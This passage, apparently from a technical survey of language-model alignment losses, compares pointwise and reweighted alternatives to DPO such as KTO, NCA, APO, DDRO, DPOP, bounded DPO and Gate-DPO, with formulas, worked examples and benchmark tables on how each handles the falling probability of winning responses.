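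Gorbatovski and colleagues also describe ASFT, a pointwise counterpart of ORPO. Its alignment term is $-\log p_w - \log(1-p_l)$, which is ORPO's alignment term without the part that falls when both responses become less probable. ORPO's term slightly favoured policy B. ASFT's term favours policy A, because it is lower for A (2.06) than for the reference model (2.11) or B (2.18).

### What a single label can and can't tell the model

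Each term of a pointwise loss needs only one response and a label marking it as good or bad. A developer can therefore train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, who rarely see two answers to the same prompt. A pairwise loss can't use most of these ratings.

DPO's derivation relies on $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancelling when the rewards of the winning and losing responses are subtracted. A pointwise loss scores each response separately, so the term doesn't cancel and the loss depends on where the reward's zero point is set.

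Suppose a prompt has three responses with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, all equally likely under the reference model, and $\beta$ is 1. The best policy gives them implicit rewards of 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31. If the data compare only the second response with the third, DPO allows the second to keep its implicit reward of −0.31. A pointwise loss pushes that reward above zero, although the best policy would cut the second response's probability from 33% to 24%. Preventing displacement is a mistake in this case, because the first response is much better and isn't in the pair.

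### KTO's value function

The best-known loss for unpaired data is KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024). It borrows from prospect theory, an account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people make decisions under uncertainty. In that theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point $z_0$. A gain of size $g$ has a value of $g^{\alpha}$, and a loss of the same size has a value of $-\lambda g^{\alpha}$.

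In experiments with monetary gambles, the median values were $\alpha = 0.88$ and $\lambda = 2.25$. With these values, a gain of \$100 is worth 58 units and a loss of \$100 is worth −129. The curve flattens as amounts grow, and a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size.

The power function made training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with a sigmoid, which also flattens in both directions. The outcome becomes the response's log-ratio $u$, and two weights, $\lambda_D$ for desirable examples and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable ones, take the place of $\lambda$:

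$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(u - z_0)) & \text{if the response is desirable},\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - u)) & \text{if it is undesirable}.\end{cases}$$

The loss on an example is its weight minus $v$, so training maximises the average value. If the data come as pairs, the winning response counts as desirable and the losing one as undesirable. With both weights at 1 and $z_0$ at zero, the loss in the running example is 0.83 for policy A and 0.85 for policy B, compared with 1 for the reference model. KTO therefore favours A only slightly.

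KTO's sigmoid also treats extreme examples differently from a logarithmic loss. Suppose the log-probability of a winning response has fallen by 50 nats, with $\beta = 0.1$. Under $-\log\sigma(r_w)$ its incentive weight would be 0.099, about double the starting value. Under KTO it would be 0.0007, down from 0.025. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a desirable example with a very low reward may simply have the wrong label. They acknowledge that KTO may also ignore examples that are hard but necessary. The small weight also means that KTO does little to restore a winning response's probability once displacement has gone far.

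Contradictory labels also affect KTO and DPO differently. As an earlier section showed, DPO's optimum can leave the majority's choice less probable than its rival if the reference model strongly favours the rival. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a KTO update moves relative probability towards the majority's choice when the two weights are equal. This comparison is uneven because it sets a KTO update against DPO's optimum. If a share $p$ of judges approve of a response, its terms in the KTO loss sum to a constant minus $(2p-1)\,\sigma(\beta(u-z_0))$. With $z_0$ fixed, this sum keeps falling as $u$ rises for any majority, so 51% approval and unanimous approval lead to the same extreme.

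### The reference point and its estimate

Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge a response against everything the model could have written, so they set $z_0$ to the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. Gradients do not flow through $z_0$, which only shifts the point where the sigmoid flattens. If the policy raises a desirable response's probability by a crude change that also raises $z_0$, the response gains little value.

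Measuring the divergence properly would require fresh samples, which are slow to generate. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. Using each prompt's own response would give a poor estimate, because annotators chose these responses as especially good or bad and their log-ratios are unusually large. If four mismatched pairs had log-ratios of 3, −1, 4 and 2 nats, $z_0$ would be 2, and the winning response under policy A would be at the reference point.

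This estimate is biased, as Ethayarajh and colleagues say, and it requires an extra pass through the model. If developers have already fine-tuned the model on the same desirable responses, the estimate quickly approaches zero and they can skip it.

The floor at zero matters for displacement because a general fall in probabilities can't push the reference point below zero. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents an extension, PKTO, that takes its reference point from the average reward of the winning responses in the batch. If those responses all lose the same amount of reward, the reference point falls with them and their value does not change. PKTO also puts both responses inside one sigmoid, so it is no longer pointwise.

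### Setting the class weights

Unpaired data often contain far more examples of one kind than the other. Let $n_D$ and $n_U$ be the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that satisfy

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}.$$

With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, $\lambda_U$ would be 1 and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15, so that the total weight on good examples equals or slightly exceeds the total on bad ones. This range comes from experiments, which suggest reversing the emphasis for tasks where avoiding bad responses matters most, such as preventing toxic output.

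They used this rule when testing whether KTO's results depended on training data that came from preference pairs. Before training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, they discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples. With $\lambda_D$ raised to 13.33 to compensate, KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full set of pairs. Most of the undesirable examples no longer had a desirable counterpart, so the pairs can't explain KTO's success.

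The best setting within the range varies by task. The table shows scores for a fine-tuned Mistral 7B model after training on equal numbers of both kinds of example, with $\lambda_U = 1$. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| $\lambda_D$ | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Increasing the value from 1 to 1.33 stays within the recommended range but lowers the BBH score by 7 points. DPO scored 40.0 and 44.1 on the same two tests.

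### How far psychology supports KTO

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that losses succeed partly because they reflect human biases. They define a class of *human-aware losses*, which apply a non-decreasing value function to the log-ratio minus a reference point, and prove that DPO is one of them. In their tests, two losses from this class did at least as well as two from outside it, but the difference was statistically significant only for models with 13 billion parameters or more.

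Changes to KTO's design also lowered its scores. Removing the reference point lowered the GSM8K score by 4.0 points and the BBH score by 3.6. Replacing the sigmoid with its logarithm, which does not flatten for bad outcomes, lowered them by 11.0 and 9.4 points. Replacing the sigmoid with a straight line reduced the BBH score to 6.1.

These results support a reference point and a curve that flattens at both ends, but not necessarily a psychological explanation for them, because such a curve also limits the influence of mislabelled examples and keeps the loss bounded. The results don't support loss aversion, the best-known part of prospect theory. The default weights treat gains and losses equally, and the recommended range gives gains the same weight or more, whereas people in the gambling experiments gave losses more than twice as much weight as gains. The weights also depend on an example's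 label, so a desirable response keeps the weight $\lambda_D$ even when its log-ratio is below the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that people almost certainly value text differently from monetary gambles. KTO is therefore best judged by its results rather than by the theory that inspired it.

In a test on data without pairs, Mistral 7B trained with KTO on only one response per prompt from the OpenAssistant dataset beat the fine-tuning targets in 63% of comparisons. The same model trained with DPO on all the pairs beat them in 60%. The confidence intervals overlap, but KTO used 72% less data.

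Displacement can still occur with KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that if the learning rate is too high, the rewards of both desirable and undesirable examples decline.

### Classification against a fixed zero

Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) gives the zero point a precise meaning. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, imagine drawing a response from either the optimal policy or the reference model, with equal odds, and guessing which one produced it. The probability that it came from the optimal policy is

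$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right).$$

A log-ratio of zero therefore means that the response is equally likely to have come from either. Training a classifier on this task with the policy's own log-ratio as its score recovers the optimal policy, provided the model is flexible enough. For a preference pair, the loss becomes

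$$-\log\sigma(r_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-r_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-r_l).$$

The winning response appears twice, once as a sample from the optimal policy and once as an ordinary sample from the reference model. The two terms balance at a reward of $\log 2$, or 6.9 nats at $\beta = 0.1$, so NCA stops pushing the winner up at a finite level but sets no floor for the loser. (The derivation itself requires $\beta = 1$, and the scaling is a practical addition.)

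Unlike DPO, NCA can also use numerical ratings of several responses to one prompt. A companion loss, InfoNCA, trains the model to identify which of several candidates came from the optimal policy. It reduces to DPO when there are two candidates and the better one is always the target.

When Chen, He and colleagues trained Mistral models on pairs of answers to reasoning problems, DPO made the winning responses less probable and NCA made them more probable. The 7-billion-parameter model's average over eight reasoning, coding and mathematics tests rose from 24.5 to 25.5 with DPO and to 35.7 with NCA. For the larger Mixtral model, DPO lowered the average from 56.3 to 50.1, while NCA raised it to 57.9. The researchers suggest that keeping winning responses probable helps in reasoning because they are often the correct answers, but the researchers did not isolate this cause. They think DPO may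 suit the data better for general tasks such as summarising and role play.

Anchored preference optimisation (APO) starts from the possibility that the winning response is worse than what the model already writes. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, give the example of a model whose answers deserve 9 out of 10, trained on winners that deserve 8 and losers that deserve 6. Raising the winners' probability could make this model worse. The problem is a practical one, since models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of UltraFeedback's winning responses. They offer two losses:

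$$\text{APO-zero: } -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \text{APO-down: } \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

APO-zero pushes the winning response's reward above zero and the losing response's reward below it. Apart from a constant, it is KTO on pairs with equal weights and the reference point fixed at zero. APO-down lowers both rewards while widening the margin between them, so it is only partly pointwise. By design, its loss is lower for policy B (−0.29), which displaced the winning response, than for policy A (−0.12).

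To test the two losses, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 18 epochs on four sets of pairs built from the same 32,000 prompts. The table gives the average change in score over all 18 checkpoints on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers.

| Source of the pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' answers, ranked by a judge | −0.7 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
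| The model's own answers, ranked by a judge | +0.6 | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| The model's answer against GPT-4 Turbo's revision of it | −1.7 | +2.9 | −5.2 |
| The model's answer against a new GPT-4 Turbo answer | −6.9 | −2.7 | −12.5 |

The first and third rows fit the argument. APO-down does best when the winners are mostly worse than the model, and APO-zero does best when they are better. In the second row, APO-zero had the best single checkpoint, but APO-down had the best average. In the last row, the winners came from a stronger model, but every preference loss lowered the average score, while ordinary fine-tuning on the winners raised it by 0.5. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant differences between the answers in those pairs. So the quality of the winners doesn't by itself determine which loss to use.

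### Estimating a ratio of densities

DIL and DDRO use *density ratio estimation*, a group of statistical methods that compare two distributions by learning the ratio of their probabilities directly. Let $p^+$ be the distribution of winning responses to a prompt and $p^-$ the distribution of losing ones.

According to Chen, Wu and colleagues, DIL derives from bounds used in imitation learning, where a model learns by copying good behaviour. They list three versions. The one they call DIL-BCE is the simple pointwise loss above with $\beta = 1$. If a classifier sees equal numbers of winning and losing responses, its best possible score for a response is $\log(p^+/p^-)$. DIL-BCE uses the log-ratio as that score, so at its minimum

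$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{p^+(y \mid x)}{p^-(y \mid x)}.$$

The gradients of the other two versions vanish at the same ratio. If the losing responses were typical samples from the reference model, the policy would reproduce the winning distribution exactly. Otherwise, the probabilities required by this ratio may not sum to one, in which case no policy can match it everywhere.

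DDRO (direct density ratio optimisation) estimates the inverse ratio, $p^-/p^+$, and adds an assumption that ties it to the policy. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, suppose that the reference model writes all the responses and that annotators approve the same share $t$ of them for every prompt. The reference model is then a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}} = t\,p^+ + (1-t)\,p^-.$$

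The aim is to make the policy equal to $p^+$. Given the mixture, a candidate policy implies a value for $p^-$ as well, and DDRO fits the resulting ratio to both sets of data. With $t = 1/2$, the loss on a pair is, up to a constant,

$$-u - \log(2 - e^{v}),$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the log-ratios of the winning and losing responses. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the winning response. The loss is −2.7 for policy A and 4.3 for policy B, against 0 for the reference model, so policy B is clearly worse than no training.

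Neither method needs the Bradley-Terry model because neither converts rewards into choices. Both compare how often a response appears among winners and among losers, so the preferences behind the labels can take any form, even circular ones. Higuchi and Suzuki prove that DDRO is *consistent*, meaning that under its assumptions the policy approaches $p^+$ as the data grow, if the model can express $p^+$.

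However, the mixture assumption limits how far $p^+$ can rise above the reference probability. By Bayes' rule, $p^+$ equals the reference probability times the response's approval rate, divided by $t$. With $t = 1/2$, even a response that everyone approves only doubles in probability, a gain of 0.69 nats. Policy A's winning response has already gained more than that. RLHF with a small $\beta$ would concentrate far more probability on the best answers. The assumption also fails for datasets such as UltraFeedback, where other models wrote the responses.

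The consistency theorem also has practical limits. Its error bound is divided by the square of the smallest probability that $p^+$ gives to any response it can produce. For a response with a log-probability of −100, that factor is about $10^{87}$, so the bound is too loose to be useful for a dataset of realistic size. The theorem also covers only the plain loss, which Higuchi and Suzuki modified in their experiments because it produced spikes in the gradient. They wrapped each example's loss in another function to limit the spikes. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, this version matched or exceeded KTO on four of five benchmarks, and did about as well as DPO or slightly better on paired data.

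One source of instability is the term $2 - e^v$, which reaches zero if a losing response becomes twice as probable as under the reference model, making the loss infinite. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) reports that DDRO's ratio often diverges, and proposes comparing $p^+$ with a mixture of $p^+$ and $p^-$ instead. If $p^+$ makes up half of that mixture, the ratio cannot exceed 2.

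### What the two responses still share

A pointwise loss scores the winning and losing responses in separate terms, but both terms update the same parameters. The loss can change the weight on each response's gradient but not how much the two gradients overlap, so lowering the probability of the losing response can still lower that of the winning one. Unpaired data don't remove the problem, because the gradient for an undesirable answer to one prompt can overlap with the gradient for a desirable answer to another.

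The simple pointwise loss starts with equal weights, so its first step points in the same direction as DPO's. In the earlier example, the winning response's log-probability stops falling once its weight is 1.2 times the losing response's. As the losing response's reward drops, its weight shrinks while the winning response's weight grows. If the gradients stayed fixed, the winning response would lose about 0.33 nats at $\beta = 0.1$ before starting to recover, and 0.03 nats at $\beta = 1$. Under the same conditions, it would never recover with DPO, because DPO's weights stay equal.

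Chen, Wu and colleagues observed a similar contrast when they trained Mistral 7B with DPO and with DIL-BCE. Both losses widened the margin, but DPO lowered the log-probabilities of winning and losing responses together, whereas DIL-BCE lowered those of losing responses without strongly lowering those of winning ones. They note that this separation may begin only after an early stage of training, as one would expect from the equal starting weights. The curves come from a single model, and they track only the responses in the pairs, so they don't show which other responses gained the probability taken from the losing ones.

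## Weighting the winning and losing parts of the gradient

Pointwise losses can keep the winning response's probability from falling because their two incentive weights become unequal during training. A developer can also directly increase the weight on the winning response or reduce the weight on the losing one, without changing the rest of DPO. How unequal the weights should be depends on the gradients of the two responses in each pair, and making them too unequal raises the probability of both responses.

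### Incentive weights of common losses

Chen, Wu and colleagues derived the incentive weights of thirteen losses by differentiating each loss with respect to the two log-probabilities. The table lists the weights for six of these losses and applies them to the running example. $m$ is the reward margin as each loss defines it, $u$ and $v$ are the log-ratios of the winning and losing responses, and $h$ is $u - v$. $n_w$ and $n_l$ are the token counts of the winning and losing responses, and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the sigmoid.

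| Loss | Winning weight $d_w$ | Losing weight $d_l$ | $d_w/d_l$, start | $d_w/d_l$, A | $d_w/d_l$, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta\sigma(-m)$ | $\beta\sigma(-m)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| IPO | $2(\frac{1}{2\beta}-h)$ | $2(\frac{1}{2\beta}-h)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SimPO | $\frac{\beta}{n_w}\sigma(\gamma-m)$ | $\frac{\beta}{n_l}\sigma(\gamma-m)$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| CPO | $\beta\sigma(-m)+1$ | $\beta\sigma(-m)$ | 15 | 18 | 18 |
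| KTO | $\lambda_D\beta\,\sigma'(\beta(u-z_0))$ | $\lambda_U\beta\,\sigma'(\beta(v-z_0))$ | 1 | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| DIL-BCE | $\sigma(-u)$ | $\sigma(v)$ | 1 | 18 | 160,000 |

The ratios assume $\beta = 0.1$ for CPO and KTO. For KTO, they also assume equal class weights and a reference point of zero. Chen, Wu and colleagues leave $\beta$ and the reference point out of KTO's weights, but the table includes them. DIL-BCE's ratio is very large under policy B because the losing response's log-probability has already fallen by 12 nats and the loss has almost stopped pushing it down.

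Unequal weights remove the guarantee that the margin between the two log-probabilities never shrinks. In the earlier example of overlapping gradients, with norms 2 and 3 and a cosine of 0.8, CPO's starting weights of 1.07 and 0.07 would raise the winning log-probability at a rate of 3.9 and the losing one at 4.5, so the margin would shrink even though the winning response becomes more likely.

### The band in which the responses separate

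Chen, Wu and colleagues ask which ratios avoid both failures. Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between the two gradients $s_w$ and $s_l$, and suppose it is positive. According to the gradient-flow equations, the winning response does not fall if $d_w\|s_w\|^2$ is at least $d_l\,\rho\|s_w\|\|s_l\|$, and the losing response does not rise if $d_w\,\rho\|s_w\|\|s_l\|$ is at most $d_l\|s_l\|^2$. Dividing through gives

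$$\rho\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|}.$$

They call this interval the *disentanglement band*. With norms 2 and 3 and a cosine of 0.8, it runs from $0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.2$ to $1.5/0.8 = 1.875$. DPO's ratio of 1 is too low, so both responses lose probability. The three cases from the earlier section fall on different sides of the band:

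| Norm of $s_w$ | Norm of $s_l$ | Cosine | Band | Effect of DPO's ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.2 to 1.875 | both fall |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 to 3 | winner rises, loser falls |
| 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.53 to 0.83 | both rise |

No fixed ratio works for all three. The upper limit on the ratio is $1/\rho^2$ times the lower limit, a factor of 4 at a cosine of 0.5 but only 1.1 at 0.95, so the range of workable ratios is narrow when the two responses are very similar. If the cosine is zero or negative, any positive weights work.

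The measured ratios mostly match the behaviour of the likelihoods. In models from the Pythia family, the ratios for DPO and IPO often dropped below the band's lower edge, and both responses then lost probability. CPO's ratio tended to drift towards the upper edge or past it, and both responses gained probability. DIL-BCE's ratio stayed near the middle in the run that Chen, Wu and colleagues show in detail. Separate loss terms do not guarantee a ratio within the band, since DDRO's lay visibly outside it on Pythia 2.8B. Like the flow equations, the band leaves out the effect of other pairs.

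### Reward calibration

The ratio $d_w/d_l$ fluctuates during training, so Chen, Wu and colleagues aim for the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale, $\|s_l\|/\|s_w\|$. At that ratio the two gradients contribute equally to the size of the update. Their method, *reward calibration*, rescales the gradients of the loss without changing its value. If $r$ is the current ratio and $r^*$ the target, it multiplies the winning weight by $\sqrt{r^*/r}$ and divides the losing weight by the same factor.

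In the example, the target is 1.5. DPO's two equal weights become 1.22 and 0.82 times their original size, and the rates of change become

| | Winning response | Losing response | Margin in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.8 | −4.2 | +3.4 |
| DPO with reward calibration | +1.0 | −1.5 | +2.4 |

The winning response now gains probability, but the margin grows more slowly. The rescaled updates are also no longer the gradient of DPO's loss, so the proof that DPO's minimum matches the RLHF policy doesn't automatically apply to them.

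Computing the norms over the whole network for every pair would be slow, so the method computes them only over the output layer, or over the last adapter layers if the developer trains a small set of added weights. It also smooths the estimates over successive steps. On Mistral 7B, this approximation gave nearly the same band as the full gradients. Training took about 11.4 hours with calibration and 11 without.

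Calibration usually brought the ratio back into the band and kept the probability of the winning responses from falling. Its effect on the models' ability was much less consistent. The table gives average benchmark scores with and without calibration for models trained on UltraFeedback, over four tests for Pythia and six for the other models.

| Loss | Pythia 2.8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
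| DPO | 26.9 to 28.8 | 24.3 to 36.4 | 44.8 to 45.3 |
| SimPO | 26.5 to 28.8 | 36.4 to 36.4 | 45.5 to 45.8 |
| CPO | 29.2 to 29.5 | 35.9 to 36.3 | 45.3 to 45.3 |
| DIL-BCE | 28.3 to 28.7 | 36.4 to 36.3 | 43.7 to 45.1 |
| DDRO | 29.6 to 28.3 | 16.5 to 36.3 | 45.3 to 45.2 |

The two very large gains on Mistral arise because the uncalibrated runs did badly. The model averaged 36.1 before preference training, so calibrated DPO ended only 0.3 points above where it started. Uncalibrated DDRO had failed, scoring zero on both mathematics tests. Uncalibrated DPO's low average is harder to explain, because it scored about as well as guessing on two multiple-choice tests but still solved 37.6% of GSM8K problems, as many as the models whose performance had not collapsed. A two-epoch run without calibration also averaged 36.8, so the 12-point drop may be an accident of one run or its evaluation.

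Elsewhere the gains were small or absent, and on Pythia uncalibrated DDRO had the best score in the table. Its ratio was outside the band, and moving it inside lowered the score by 1.3 points. Chen, Wu and colleagues accept that their preferred pattern is not always the best one. The clearest gain in open-ended writing came from Pythia 2.8B, where calibrated DPO had a win rate of 70.6% against the baseline on AlpacaEval 2 prompts. The win rate for DIL-BCE, whose ratio needed less correction, was 51.4%.

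### Adding weight to the winning response

The simplest way to raise $d_w$ is to add a fine-tuning term to DPO's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

*Rethinking DPO* credits this loss to several 2024 projects, including iterative reasoning preference optimisation. Unlike CPO, the loss keeps the reference model. The winning weight becomes $\beta\,\sigma(-m) + \alpha$, while the losing weight remains $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$.

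A constant $\alpha$ can't keep the ratio steady, because the DPO part shrinks as the reward margin grows. In the example with a band from 1.2 to 1.875, the ratio would start at exactly 1.2 with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$. If the gradients stayed fixed, it would pass the top of the band at a margin of about 2, and from then on the losing response would gain probability too. With $\alpha = 1$ the ratio would start at 21. If the fine-tuning term were divided by the number of tokens, $\alpha = 1$ would add only 0.02 to the weight for the 50-token winning response, and the ratio would start at 1.4.

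*Rethinking DPO* demonstrates the danger of a large added term by training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. Under DPO, the winning and losing responses both became less probable. The added term reversed the fall, but it drove the winning responses' probability towards 100% and moved the model far from the reference model. Training for 100 epochs is an extreme test, chosen to show the eventual effect of each loss.

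DPO-Positive, or DPOP, adds weight only when the winning response needs it. The loss subtracts a penalty from the margin if the winning response's implicit reward $r_w$ is negative:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_w - r_l - \lambda\max(0, -r_w)\big).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, policy A incurs no penalty because its winning reward, 0.2, is positive, so its loss is 0.403, as under DPO. Policy B has a winning reward of −0.5, so the penalty cuts its margin from 0.7 to 0.2 and raises its loss to 0.598. DPOP therefore gives policy B a higher loss than policy A, but still a lower one than the reference model, whose loss is 0.693. Policy B's loss would exceed the reference model's only if $\lambda$ were above 1.4.

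In DPOP, the ratio of the winning weight to the losing weight is 1 when the winning response is above its reference probability and jumps to $1+\lambda$ when it is below. In the example of overlapping gradients, the DPO term lowers the winning response's probability until it falls below the reference, and the penalty then raises it again. The winning response would hover around its original probability while the losing one kept falling. *Rethinking DPO* reports a similar result in a toy task with four prompts and four responses to each. DPOP stopped the winning responses from losing probability, but one of them ended at almost exactly its starting probability. Some responses outside the pairs also gained probability.

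The same paper's main objection is that a policy can bring DPOP's loss to zero by driving the losing response's probability to zero, as long as the winning response keeps some fixed probability, however small. The penalty subtracts a finite amount, which a further drop in the losing response's probability can always offset.

### Taking weight off the losing response

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the losing reward by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

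$$-\log\sigma\big(r_w - f\,r_l\big).$$

The ratio of the weights becomes $1/f$, so $f$ must be between 0.53 and 0.83 to stay within the band in the example. The loss also becomes sensitive to changes common to both responses' log-ratios. If both fall by 7 nats, as they do between policy A and policy B, the margin at $f = 0.75$ drops from 0.575 to 0.4.

Values above 1 have the opposite effect, because the margin then grows when the log-probabilities of both responses fall by the same amount. That probably explains why Llama 3 8B soon began to produce unreadable text when Yang, Jiang and colleagues trained it with $f = 1.05$.

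A factor of $f$ weakens the push on the losing response by the same proportion throughout training. *Rethinking DPO* proposes a loss, bounded DPO, that eases off as the losing response becomes less probable. In DPO's margin, it replaces the policy's probability for the losing response with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x).$$

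The mixture probability of the losing response cannot drop below $1-\lambda$ times its reference probability, however improbable the response becomes under the policy. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the losing response can therefore contribute at most 0.69 nats to the log-ratio margin, and any further gain has to come from the winning response.

A short argument turns this into a floor for the winning response. If the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, then

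$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x)} \ge \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

and since the mixture is at least $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$, the winning response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ times its reference probability. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it can lose no more than 0.69 nats. The guarantee covers training on a single pair. With a whole dataset, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, and those pairs have no floor.

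Bounded DPO also has no natural stopping point, because its loss for a single pair is lowest when the policy gives the winning response a probability of 1, regardless of the probability the reference model assigns to it. Even so, the policy stayed close to the reference model in the 100-epoch test.

*Rethinking DPO* justifies the bound partly by noting that DPO's gradient with respect to $\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ contains the factor $1/\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, which grows without limit as the losing response's probability approaches zero. This factor cancels when the gradient is taken with respect to the log-probability, and DPO's weight then never exceeds $\beta$. Bounded DPO's advantage is that its weight on the losing response goes to zero as that response becomes less likely. At $\lambda = 0.5$, this weight equals the winning response's weight times $\sigma(v)$, so a losing response whose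 log-probability has fallen by 5 nats gets less than 1% of the winning response's weight.

The next table gives the paper's scores after training Qwen2.5 models on UltraFeedback for IFEval and on a dataset of reasoning problems for GSM8K.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with a fine-tuning term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
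| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded DPO has the highest score in every column, and it beat DPO at every $\lambda$ in a separate test. But each score comes from one training run, and a two-point gap on IFEval is about ten of its 541 prompts.

### Gating by the losing response's probability

Mouiche and Bahi also weaken the push on losing responses that are already improbable, because pushing these down is what causes squeezing. Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the losing log-ratio $v$ by a gate $g$ between 0 and 1:

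$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(u - g\,v)\big), \qquad g = \sigma\big(50\,(s-\tau)\big).$$

In one version, $s$ is the geometric mean of the losing response's token probabilities and $\tau$ is 0.1. In the other, $s$ is the tenth percentile of those probabilities and $\tau$ is 0.005. Training treats the gate as a constant, so the policy can't learn to lower the loss by changing it.

Unlike bounded DPO, the gate depends on how probable the losing response is now, not on how far that probability has fallen. In the running example, the geometric mean for the losing response is 0.105 under the reference model, 0.093 under policy A and 0.078 under policy B. The corresponding gate values are 0.57, 0.41 and 0.25, so the ratio of the weights rises from 1.8 to 2.4 and 4.0.

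The gate also affects the weight on the winning response. When the losing log-ratio is negative, a smaller $g$ reduces the margin, so the loss takes longer to level off. Under policy A, the winning weight would be 0.040, compared with 0.033 for DPO.

All the losses in the next table start at 0.693 and use $\beta = 0.1$.

| Loss | $d_w/d_l$ at the start | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 0.403 | 0.403 |
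| DPOP, $\lambda = 1$ | 1 | 0.403 | 0.598 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.75$ | 1.3 | 0.446 | 0.513 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | 1.8 | 0.510 | 0.798 |
| Bounded DPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 2 | 0.568 | 0.932 |

Gate-DPO and bounded DPO are the only two for which policy B is worse than no training.

In the Pythia-410M runs described earlier, Mouiche and Bahi also measured the change in unrelated responses. The table shows average changes in nats.

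| Loss | Winning responses | Margin | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | 14.5 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | 14.8 | −25.1 |
| IPO | −1.0 | 8.5 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | 7.8 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | +1.2 | 8.5 | −1.4 |
| Gate-DPO, tenth percentile | +1.3 | 8.9 | −3.9 |

The gate reversed the displacement and spared most of the unrelated responses. Cal-DPO came close to the same result without a gate, by setting a target for each response. The tenth-percentile gate worked about as well as the other one even though its formula keeps $g$ at or above 0.44, which suggests a moderate reduction was enough.

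With the gate, winning responses gained probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. DPO without the gate did little harm in some of these combinations. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, it lowered the log-probability of winning responses by only 0.06 nats on Anthropic's data and raised it by 1.13 nats on UltraFeedback.

The evidence on answer quality is limited. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared responses from gated and ungated models and preferred the gated ones in all 32 comparisons, by margins from 52.0% to 68.7%. But every comparison used the same 30 prompts, so the 32 results aren't independent. Mouiche and Bahi list standard benchmarks and tests of safety against helpfulness as future work.

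### SLIME's three terms

SimPO has no reference model to hold either response in place. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, also do without one but add protection for both responses. Let $\Delta$ be the winning response's log-probability minus the losing one's. With their settings, the loss is the sum of

$$-0.1\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x),$$

$$0.1\;\mathbb{E}_{t \in y_l}\Big[\text{softplus}\big(-\log\pi_\theta(t \mid x) - 1.25\big)^{2.5}\Big],$$

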